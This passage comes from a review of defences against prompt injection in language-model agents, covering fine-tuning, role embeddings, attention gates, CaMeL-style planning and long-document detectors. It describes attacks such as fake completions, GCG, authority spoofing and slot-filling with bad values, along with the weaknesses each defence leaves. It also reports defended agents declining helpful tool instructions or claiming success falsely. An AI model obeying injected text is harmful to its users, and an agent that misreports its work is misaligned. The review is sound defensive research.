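| Fake completion, the real delimiters | 96 → 0 | 96 → 0 |
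| Fake completion, slightly altered delimiters | 96 → 1 | 96 → 1 |
| TAP | 97 → 9 | 100 → 36 |
| GCG | 97 → 58 | 99 → 56 |

StruQ stopped nearly every attack that people wrote in advance, including ones in Chinese and Spanish. A result of 0 in 208 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.8%. The last two rows show attacks that search for text that works. TAP has a language model rewrite the attack for each example, and GCG finds a suffix of odd tokens using the target model's gradients, which show how each token affects the output. GCG still succeeded against StruQ more than half the time. StruQ had almost no effect on helpfulness, which went from 67.2% to 67.6% on Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% on Mistral.

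The defense's success depended heavily on the training examples. Without the filter and reserved tokens, the strongest of six handwritten attacks succeeded 41% of the time on an ordinary Llama, 16% after training on plain injections alone, and 0% after training on both plain injections and fake completions. Training the model to reject any query with unfamiliar delimiters raised the strongest attack's success rate to 70% and caused the model to start rejecting harmless queries.

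### SecAlign: training against the wrong answer

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely but does not directly make the attacker's answer less likely. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one label lowers the probability of the other. But a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so the right one can become more likely at the expense of irrelevant ones, while the probability of the attacker's answer stays the same.

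The SecAlign method therefore shows the model both answers. In Chen and colleagues' example, the prompt asks for a Python function for the task in the data. The data asks for a test of whether a number is prime, and then, in a sentence from another training example, whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function. The rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use to teach a model which of two answers people like better. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

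loss = −log σ( β × [ change in log p(preferred) − change in log p(rejected) ] )

Each change is relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training, which keeps the model from drifting too far. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of the Python function by 2 and lowers that of the dinosaur answer by 45. The bracket is then 47, which β scales to 4.7. σ(4.7) is 0.991, so the loss is 0.009. No person has to judge the answers, because the way the example was built determines which one is right.

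In a test on Llama-7B, the average log probability of the attacker's answer fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign, while the preferred answers stayed about as likely. SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0% on all five tested models. The strongest of three search-based attacks succeeded 97% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%.

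A larger test used SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 examples, each with a different injected task, and varied the injection's position in the data. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent. Utility measures answer quality relative to the undefended model, so 50 means the answers are equally good.

| | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, start of data | 54.7 | 2.1 | 11.0 |
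| Attack success, middle | 39.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Attack success, end | 64.0 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Utility | 50.0 | 18.9 | 46.6 |

With this many examples, chance explains a gap of only a point or two. The undefended model obeyed injections most often at the end of the data and least often in the middle, the same U shape that older models showed when they looked up facts. Every injection in SecAlign's training came at the end of the data, and the trained model was most vulnerable to injections at the start. The StruQ model obeyed very few injections, but it had also stopped answering its users properly.

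### The model that ignored its user

The harm from always putting the injection at the end became clear in a larger model. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the model's utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment, and the agent returned nothing.

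The model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, because the last instruction in the training data was always the attacker's. In an agent, the system message already contains several instructions, so the last one is the user's request.

Chen and colleagues made two changes. They moved half of the plain injections to the beginning of the data, so 45% of all training examples had one at the start, 45% had one at the end, and 10% had a fake completion, which makes sense only at the end. They also replaced the preferred and rejected answers, which came from an outdated OpenAI model, with the undefended model's own answers to the clean request and to the injected one. The chat template has a separate role for untrusted text. The table shows the effect of each change separately, in per cent.

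| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | SEP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8 | 14.7 | 99.7 |
| Original SecAlign | 6.2 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Own answers, injection always at the end | 15.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Both positions, outdated model's answers | 15.5 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Both positions, GPT-5's answers | 57.7 | 7.7 | 36.2 |
| Both positions, own answers (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

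Neither change was enough alone. The three versions with no successful attacks on AgentDojo completed few legitimate tasks, so the lack of successful attacks is weak evidence that they are secure. Training a Llama model on GPT-5's answers, which are presumably better than its own, led to lower utility and security than training it on its own answers, apparently because part of the training went into imitating GPT-5's style.

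Meta-SecAlign scored higher than the undefended Llama on AgentDojo tasks, although a security measure has no obvious reason to improve performance. The undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or restarted its calls in a loop. Training removed these faults, but the researchers could not find out why. The other models did not show this gain. Qwen3.6-27B's task score fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. All of the Llama-3.3-70B tests on AgentDojo also repeated the user's request after tool results, so training alone does not explain that model's low attack success rate.

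Meta-SecAlign's training data contained only short, single questions and no tool calls, yet the protection carried over to agents. The model could also still work with commands in its input. When asked to rewrite imperative sentences more clearly, it rewrote 78.9% of them correctly, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, which tended to follow them instead. However, GCG attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

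In the same study's tests of commercial models, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro, but attacks on SEP succeeded 52.6% and 74.6% of the time. SEP is the harsher test because it tries six versions of each injection and counts a success if any one works. Still, the gap suggests that these models resist what looks like an attack on an agent but will answer an ordinary extra question wherever it appears. That would fit Ye and colleagues' view that models memorise attacks, but it would also fit models that treat the extra question as harmless. The companies' services may also contain other defences, so the rates may not reflect the models alone.

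### Other wrong lessons

A shortcut is a cue that works in training but fails elsewhere. Position at the end of the input is one, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found two others in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned models in a simple, controlled setting to tell system text from user text, and the models often relied on the type of task or on how close the text was to the beginning of the input.

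The second cue resembles Ye and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-20b treats early text as system text. Because the system message nearly always comes first, a model that follows the earliest text gives the same answer as one that follows the system message on almost every training example.

More varied training data helped only partly. Wang and colleagues call this a cycle of patches, since each new kind of example removes one shortcut and leaves others. Meta-SecAlign's change of position is one such patch, though a very effective one. Wang and colleagues instead strengthen a signal that always accompanies the true boundary by changing the tokens' position numbers, as Zehle and Aßenmacher did to help a model find facts. For example, system text could take positions 1 to 60 and the user's text could start at 1,000. The jump would mark the boundary regardless of the system message's length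 or what the user wrote, and an attacker who supplies only text could not produce one. In their experiments, changing the numbers helped models learn to distinguish system text from user text and rely less on the shortcuts.

The method addresses only the boundary between system and user text, so it is harder to say whether it would work in a long session with dozens of tool results, each needing its own jump.

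Shortcuts also make defended models reject harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), by Li and colleagues, describes three in models fine-tuned against injection:

- **Position:** the model rejects a later part of the input because attacks in its training data came late.
- **Trigger words:** the model rejects a passage that contains a string common in attacks, whatever the string is doing there.
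- **Topic:** the model rejects harmless requests on subjects that its training data did not cover.

A user who puts a question after a long document could trigger a rule that flags late instructions, and a security analyst who pastes in a report about prompt injection could trigger one that flags common attack phrases. An attacker can evade these rules by moving the instruction earlier or leaving out those phrases.

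### Guidance that defended models decline

*RAISED* (October 2026) describes a subtler drawback. Tool output often contains directions that the user would want the agent to follow, and a model defended by fine-tuning may not follow them. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to change a password, and the service emails a verification code. The undefended Gemma model reads the code and changes the password. A fine-tuned model stops and asks the user for the code, or reports success without having used it.

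The researchers blame the imbalance in the training examples. The model must ignore every instruction planted in tool output, and hardly any example rewards it for acting on information from a tool. A model can then do well in training by treating tool output as information and never as a reason to act.

They give seven such tasks for Gemma-4-12B, four from benchmarks and three of their own. The model trained by supervised fine-tuning left all seven unfinished, and the one trained with SecAlign++, their name for the Meta-SecAlign recipe, left four. On Nemotron-3-Nano, supervised fine-tuning left all four tasks unfinished and SecAlign++ left two. They chose these cases because at least one defence failed, so the counts illustrate the fault but don't measure how common it is.

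AgentDyn provides broader evidence, with longer tasks in shopping, coding and daily life, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties. With no attack present, SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's utility on AgentDyn from 61.7% to 45.6%, a much larger drop than on AgentDojo. The fault is the cause this benchmark would be expected to expose, though other causes are possible.

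### RAISED: copying the undisturbed model

RAISED trains a model to behave the same way when an injection is present as it would without one. It uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and a second copy as the student.

To make the training material, the frozen copy first writes small simulated environments, each with three to six working tools, a user's request, and a program that checks whether the request has been met. It then attempts the tasks, and the researchers keep only the 10,000 runs that pass the check. Many tasks require acting on information in a tool's output, such as a corrected file name or a missing step, and some of this legitimate guidance is deliberately worded like an injection. In a separate call, the frozen copy writes injections for the tool outputs without seeing the user's request.

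The student then reads each run, with the injections in place about half the time. At every token the teacher wrote, training compares the two models' predictions:

loss = sum over tokens of KL( teacher's prediction on the clean text ‖ student's prediction on the clean or injected text )

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when the two agree. If the teacher gives 90% to one next token and 10% to another, and the student gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The KL loss trains the student to match the teacher on every prediction, including those on clean text. DPO trains the student to prefer one whole answer over another, but does not directly constrain its other predictions. On harmless questions, after equal training on the same material, the student's predictions had moved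 about 29 times as far from the original with DPO as with RAISED's objective, and 44 times as far with supervised fine-tuning.

The table compares defences on Gemma-4-12B, in per cent. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that flags tool results as injections and replaces them with a notice.

| Defence | AgentDojo utility | Utility under attack | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
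|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Request repeated after tool output | 83.5 | 64.4 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 80.4 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 54.6 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 37.9 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so RAISED's one-point drop in utility amounts to a single task. SecAlign++ was equally secure but lowered utility by about seven points. The two prompting defences hardly helped on Gemma, and delimiters may have made matters slightly worse. Even with no attack present, repeating the request cut Gemma's score on a multi-turn function-calling test from 57.0% to 33.0%.

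Prompting worked far better on a stronger model. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against an undefended Qwen3.8-27B and 0.9% of the time with either delimiters or RAISED, and delimiters preserved slightly more utility. A developer whose model already resists most injections may gain little from retraining it. But on Nemotron, delimiters lowered the rate only from 11.7% to 11.4%, while RAISED lowered it to 0.5%.

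The comparison with SecAlign++ slightly favours RAISED, which had twice as many training examples. The researchers kept SecAlign++'s training short because longer training harmed it. Doubling the training length on Nemotron cut attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also cut the model's score on short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%.

A separate experiment on Gemma held the amount of training material equal. The model scored 48.6% utility on AgentDyn after DPO on ordinary function-calling conversations. Utility rose to 55.5% with RAISED's objective alone, 55.6% with its self-written tasks alone, and 60.0% with both, so the objective and the tasks contributed about equally. Most of the benefit from the self-written tasks disappeared when the researchers stopped asking for tasks that depend on guidance from tools.

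None of this establishes that the model has learned to identify who is speaking. In Gemma, adding an injection changed the most affected layer's activations about half as much after RAISED as before (0.23, compared with 0.45). The model might react less because it has learned that tool output has no authority, or because it has learned to detect the kind of sentence its frozen copy writes when prompted for an attack. Role probes on the trained model could help separate these explanations.

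The tests could not rule out the second explanation, under which new attacks could still succeed. The benchmarks used only attacks that were fixed in advance and not tailored to the defended model. The researchers also tried PISmith, a program that learns from its successful attacks on a particular target, but in most configurations it never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They treat this as a failed experiment, not as evidence that RAISED would withstand an attacker who adapts.

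## Can separation be built into the model or the system?

Fine-tuning can make a model react less to commands in tool output, but the model still has to infer where the tool output begins and ends. In the web page example, only nine of the 6,124 tokens indicate who wrote what. The software that assembles the sequence gets each piece from a known source, so it could label every token with its source and pass the labels to the model alongside the text. An attacker's text couldn't change a label, even by imitating a role tag, because the labels don't come from the text.

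### A role vector for every token

In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prefer labels to tags for two reasons. Attackers can copy tags, and the few tokens that carry the role information probably lose their influence in a long input, such as a novel to summarise.

To each token's usual vector, or embedding, Wu and colleagues add a second learned vector for the token's role:

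input vector = token's vector + role's vector

The method uses one vector for each of four roles: system, user, outside data and the model's own output. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, this adds only 16,384 parameters. The idea comes from BERT, an older language model that used such vectors to mark which of two passages a token belonged to.

On models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the role vectors raised the average share of resisted attacks by up to 15.75% for instructions hidden in data and by up to 18.68% for a wider set of attacks. The wider set included users' attempts to extract the system message or obtain harmful answers.

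### ASIDE: turning data through a right angle

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead of a learned vector. Instructions keep their usual embeddings, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token:

data token's vector = R × token's vector

R splits the vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). If a model's vectors had only two numbers and the vector for "send" were (3, 1), the word would enter the model as (3, 1) in the user's request and as (−1, 3) in an email. Both vectors have length √10, and they are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, R rotates 2,048 pairs.

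The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters. It also preserves the angles between the embeddings of data words, so words with similar embeddings still have similar ones after rotation. The model needs fine-tuning to process rotated embeddings well. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

An email client that uses ASIDE would label the user's request as instructions and all emails as data. An attacker who sends an email cannot stop the model from rotating the vectors of the email's tokens. Even if the email contained a forged role tag and the tokenizer wrongly turned it into a special token, the model would rotate that token's vector too, so it would differ from the genuine tag's.

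### How well does ASIDE separate the two?

ASIDE's main test uses SEP, the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues also tested SecAlign. Each example has an instruction, some data, and an unrelated extra command that makes the model include a particular word in its answer. The tester runs the example once with the extra command in the instruction, where the model should obey it, and once with the command in the data, where it should not. The separation score counts only examples in which the model obeyed the command in the instruction:

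separation = examples obeyed in the instruction but not in the data ÷ examples obeyed in the instruction

Suppose a model obeys the command in the instruction in 60 of 100 examples, and in 15 of those it also obeys the command in the data. Its separation score is 45 ÷ 60 = 75%. Its SEP utility is the share of examples in which it obeys the command in the instruction, here 60%. The two figures should be read together because a model that ignores most commands wherever they appear could still have a high separation score.

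Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that contained no attacks. They compared versions with role vectors to versions that had only special tokens around each part and a prompt explaining which part was which. The table shows results for four of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Separation, delimiters | Separation, role vectors | Separation, ASIDE | SEP utility, delimiters → ASIDE |
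|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 → 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 → 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 → 66.3 |

Mistral 7B gained the most separation, 44.1 points, but its SEP utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues say utility was otherwise unchanged and attribute this drop to a brittle measure, because the model's score on a separate test of answer quality rose slightly. However, Llama 3.1 8B also lost some utility, falling from 70.3% to 63.0% on SEP and from 89.3% to 86.6% on answer quality.

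The next table gives attack success rates averaged over all six models. The role-vector averages were calculated from the figures for each model. BIPIA hides commands in emails, web pages, tables and code. The other attacks, taken from StruQ's tests, contain instructions to print a particular word.

| Attack | Delimiters | Role vectors | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
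| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Demand after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| Demand before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Qwen3 and Mistral account for nearly all of the improvement in the last row. On the other four models, attacks with the demand at both ends succeeded about 50% of the time with delimiters and 49% with ASIDE.

Fake completions in the application's real format remained a serious weakness. Judging from the published averages, on the three Llama models and Qwen2.5 they succeeded at least 96% of the time with delimiters and between about 45% and 91% of the time with ASIDE. They often worked even though the attacker could not alter the labels.

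ASIDE's labels affect what the model does. When Zverev and colleagues left the text unchanged but gave only the injected command unrotated embeddings, the model followed it nearly twice as often. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between role scores and attack success.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, the classifier was perfect at the input and stayed more accurate than the others in later layers. With role vectors, it was also perfect at the input, but later fell to about the accuracy of the ordinary model's classifier. This may be why role vectors did so little in these tests, although Wu and colleagues had reported gains even without attack examples in training.

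### Repeating the label in every layer

If the label fades inside the network, the obvious remedy is to supply it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, do this with a method they call AIR. Each layer has its own table of learned vectors, one for each level of privilege, and adds the appropriate one to every token:

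token's vector in layer j = vector arriving at layer j + layer j's vector for the token's privilege level

The method also adds a vector after the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so three privilege levels require 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 extra parameters, about 0.005% of the model.

Unlike Zverev and colleagues, Kariyappa and Suh included injected instructions in the training data. Every version then resisted nearly all handwritten attacks, so the versions differed much only under GCG, a search-based attack. The table shows the percentage of 208 examples on which GCG succeeded after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DPO.

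| Model and training | Delimiters | Role vectors at the input | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

AIR performed best in every row, though its lead in the last row is two or three examples and could be chance. The advantage of DPO is larger than it looks, because GCG ran for 200 steps against the DPO models and only 50 against the others. AIR had little effect on answer quality except in Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, where quality fell by 4.2%.

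Role vectors at the input clearly beat delimiters on the two larger models here, but made almost no difference in Zverev and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that the training here included attack examples. A model trained to ignore planted commands can use role vectors to find them, while one trained only on harmless requests gains little from learning what the vectors mean. Neither paper compares ASIDE with AIR, so it is unclear whether rotating once or adding vectors repeatedly works better.

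Several other proposals also intervene inside the network. DRIP edits the internal representations of data tokens. It aims to stop the model from obeying commands in the data while preserving the information they contain, so the model could still report that an email asks for a payment. *Adaptive orthogonal role-aware transformer for robust instruction alignment* (Yoon, Kim and Kim) combines a learned rotation in every layer with a role-dependent adjustment to attention. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) identifies neurons associated with following instructions and disables them while the model reads the outside text.

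### Larger models and agents

The tests described so far used single questions and models with at most 13 billion parameters. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested built-in separation on Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, including on tasks that use tools.

Their own method changes attention. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which separately decide how much to draw on each earlier token. Shilov and colleagues label tokens as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, and give every head a small table of gates between 0 and 1:

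share of attention to token j = gate × e^(score of token j) ÷ the total of the same expression over all tokens

The gate depends on the labels of the attending token and token j. Suppose a head would otherwise divide its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, of that attention and the injection gets 9%. Another head, perhaps one that copies facts from a page, can have gates of 1 for both. If all the text has the same label, the gates cancel out and the model behaves exactly as before.

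Training adjusts only the gates, using the SecAlign recipe. For Llama-3.3-70B, it adjusts 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for Meta-SecAlign. The table compares the two defences, with figures in per cent.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AgentDyn utility | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
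| AgentDyn attack success | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| School maths problems, after one worked example | 93.7 | 2.0 | 93.2 |

In the maths test, Meta-SecAlign often answered the worked example instead of the final question. Without the example, it scored 92.2%. Both defences were trained on the same kind of short, single-turn data, so Shilov and colleagues argue that training only the gates makes a model less likely to learn the wrong lesson from it. The maths results support this. But strict separation can also hurt performance on AgentDyn, where some tasks depend on third parties' directions, and the gates nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

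The gates also made gpt-oss-20b less likely to warn the user. When asked to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, the undefended model flagged 11.0% of the injections and the defended one 3.1%. A minority of heads had learned to pay more attention to untrusted text, and when the researchers switched on only those heads' gates, detection rose to 28.2%. Fewer than 1% of the injections succeeded against any version of the model, so the test is more informative about detection than about resistance.

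When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, it worked on single questions but did badly on agent tasks. On the single questions in SEP, attack success fell from 71.3% to 8.7%, while utility fell only from 93.0% to 89.6%. But with no attack present, the model completed just 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks and none of the 60 in AgentDyn. In 79 of the AgentDojo tasks, the agent received no tool output. In one of these, it said it was fetching the user's to-do list, then stopped without calling the tool.

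This poor result is more credible than a rival's would normally be, because three of the researchers also worked on the original ASIDE paper and the team tried several training methods. In a control using lightweight fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the model completed 64.2% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks without the rotation and 8.4% with it. The rotation therefore caused most of the drop, although training that includes tool calls might restore performance.

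### What a label leaves undecided

All these methods depend on the application to label text correctly. If a user copies a suspicious email into a chat message, the application will label the attacker's words as the user's. Web pages are also hard to label. In one test of web agents, Shilov and colleagues labelled only content written by site users as untrusted and treated the fixed parts of the interface as trusted. Doing this requires knowing how the page was built.

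ASIDE has only two labels, so a supplier's bill, a stranger's comment and the user's own notes may all count as data. Role vectors and AIR allow more levels, and Zverev and colleagues suggest using extra rotations to add them. Even with more labels, the model would still have to judge what each source has the authority to decide, as it does with delimiters.

A model can also recognise the label and still treat the content as true, as with the planted comment that only praises one shop. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists built-in separation as a research direction and describes the challenge as making labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

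Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove how far separation inside an ordinary model can go. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guess about a token's source has an error rate of

lowest error = ½ × (1 − D)

where D measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie inside the model, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If D is 0.9, at least 5% of guesses are wrong. In an ordinary model, the word "you" has the same embedding whoever wrote it, so the two kinds overlap at the input. Pant and colleagues add that training covers finitely many wordings of an attack, while the possible wordings are practically endless, and conclude that a model without enforced separation cannot guarantee perfect protection.

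The conclusion is reasonable as a claim about guarantees. Good results on a finite set of attacks prove neither that a model is safe against all others nor that some other attack will work. Pant and colleagues also cite ASIDE as exactly the kind of separation they call for, which seems generous. ASIDE's labels cannot be forged, but rotated text still feeds into the computation that chooses the model's next action, and many attacks on it succeeded. The theorem doesn't cover systems in which a separate program controls what the model may do, and these offer firmer protection.

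### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, moves the boundary out of the model and into the surrounding software. It separates control flow (which actions happen and in what order) from the data those actions use. According to *Learning to Inject* (2026), the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it encounters any untrusted text.

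Designs of this kind divide the work between two agents. A privileged agent chooses the actions and sees only trusted text. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but has no access to sensitive tools. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a certain file, the privileged agent might produce this plan:

1. Read the file.
2. Have the quarantined agent extract the amount and the account number.
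3. Pay that amount to that account.

Ordinary software then carries out the steps. Suppose an attacker adds a line to the bill telling the assistant to email the user's passport number to a stranger. This line may completely fool the quarantined agent, but the plan has no step that sends an email, and the agent that wrote the plan never reads the bill.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that because nothing flows from the quarantined agent to the privileged one, an injection cannot override the privileged agent's task. This guarantee holds however persuasive the text is and however badly the model confuses roles, provided the software is correct and the request treated as trusted really is trustworthy. As in a parameterised query, the untrusted text cannot change the structure.

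It can still fill the slots with bad values. If the attacker replaces the account number on the bill, the plan sends the money to the attacker. Russinovich found that agents can be misled this way into calling the right tool with the wrong value. If the plan includes a choice, such as booking a hotel only if its reviews are good, whoever writes the reviews can influence which branch the software takes. If the user only wants a summary, a planted comment can distort it without changing the plan.

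The software can restrict these values. If step 2 may return only a number for the amount, an attacker can choose the number but cannot pass on a sentence. A stricter approach tracks where each value came from. According to *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to the data an agent handles and enforce rules about its use. A rule might forbid payments to any account number that came from an untrusted file. That would stop the altered bill, but also every genuine bill from a new supplier unless the user approved it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more permissive version that lets agents process untrusted data and blocks only specific dangerous uses.

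The main drawback of a fixed plan is that it makes the agent less flexible. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. The agent cannot plan the steps until it reads the list, which means taking instructions from tool output. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that designs which separate planning from execution cannot handle such requests. A coding agent has a similar problem because it often needs to see an error message before deciding what to try next. *Learning to Inject* concludes that these designs sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. That is fair for open-ended work but too harsh for tasks like paying bills or filing expenses, where the steps rarely change.

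Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with designs such as CaMeL. CaMeL's fixed plan prevents the altered bill from adding an action, while ASIDE's built-in labels might make the quarantined model less likely to follow an instruction in the bill to report a different account number. The model still could not detect that the number printed on the bill was false.

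## Do long inputs weaken instructions and defences?

Most tests of trained and built-in defences used short inputs, but people give assistants whole papers and email threads. In a long input, the injected instruction, the developer's directions and any warning about untrusted text each take up a smaller share of the text. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens and concluded that short benchmarks greatly overstate how well defences work. The failures they found are serious, but length explains only some of them.

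### Four tasks and a new disguise

In the benchmark, a model reviews a scientific paper, screens a job applicant's CV, summarises an email thread or reviews a code change. The attacker wants a score of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper, a verdict that the applicant is qualified, a link of the attacker's choosing in the summary, or approval of the code. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each task, section by section. A second set contains real documents, including 100 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected in 2024.

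Five of the six handwritten attacks are familiar: a plain instruction, the same instruction after a line break, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake completion, and a combination of these. The sixth is authority spoofing, in which the attacker poses as someone whose opinion matters to the task, such as the conference's organising committee or a hiring manager. The attacker doesn't need to forge role tags. The version for papers is much longer than the other attacks. It praises the work, gives reasons for the high score and answers likely objections, so it may succeed as much because of argument and repetition as because of the claimed authority.

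The table shows attack success rates in per cent without a defence, first for the plain instruction and then for authority spoofing.

| Model | Paper review | CV screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 21 → 70 | 34 → 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 100 | 58 → 100 | 91 → 97 | 75 → 94 |
| GPT-4o | 48 → 82 | 12 → 76 | 1 → 69 | 27 → 89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59 → 79 | 18 → 98 | 0 → 68 | 30 → 86 |

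Some of these successes would have happened anyway. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes when there was no attack, so the plain instruction had no effect on that task. The four models not shown here had similar results, and authority spoofing was the most successful attack on every task. The search-based attack GCG did only a little better against Llama-3.1-8B, at 81% on emails and 92% on code. Real CVs were much harder to exploit than those GPT-5 wrote. Authority spoofing succeeded on 42% of the real CVs, but it worked every time on the other three kinds of real document.

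Newer models also failed often. Averaged over the four tasks, authority spoofing succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 98% against Qwen3.5-9B, up from 8% and 10% without an attack. This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' agent tests, in which GPT-5.6 almost never obeyed the attacker. The message format may explain much of the difference. For GPT models, Liu and colleagues put the task in the system message and the document in the user's message, so genuine role tags marked the attacker's words as the user's. The 61% success rate should concern developers who build applications this way, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 treats tool output.

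Liu and colleagues also moved the authority-spoofing text within the documents. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| CV screening | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email summary | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Code review | 53 | 85 | 87 |

With 100 documents per task, the gap between the front and the other positions is far too large to be chance in code review, but could easily be chance for emails. Attacks worked as well in the middle as at the end in every task, so there is no sign of the mid-document dip that older models showed in fact retrieval. "Front" meant the first line in code, but in papers it meant the introduction, which is already some way into the document.

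### Detectors on long documents

A detector can fail by flagging a clean document or by missing an attack. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on authority spoofing. The table gives the range of each error rate across the four tasks, in per cent.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier, known-answer detection | 100 | 0 |
| DeBERTa classifier, embedding-vector detector | 0 | 100 |
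| DataSentinel | 54–100 | 0–14 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95 | 0–5 |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43 | 0–21 |
| PIShield | 0 | 13–85 |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4 | 37–98 |

The four detectors in the first two rows gave the same verdict on every document, so they are useless here. If a conference received 1,000 papers and 10 contained an attack, Attention Tracker, at its measured rates for papers, would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 426 clean papers. PIShield would flag few if any clean papers and catch six or seven of the attacks. An editor could use PIShield as a first check, but not as the only one.

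An obvious remedy is to cut the document into pieces, run the detector on each piece, and flag the whole document if it flags any of them. A short piece dilutes the attack less. However, every additional piece is another chance of a false alarm:

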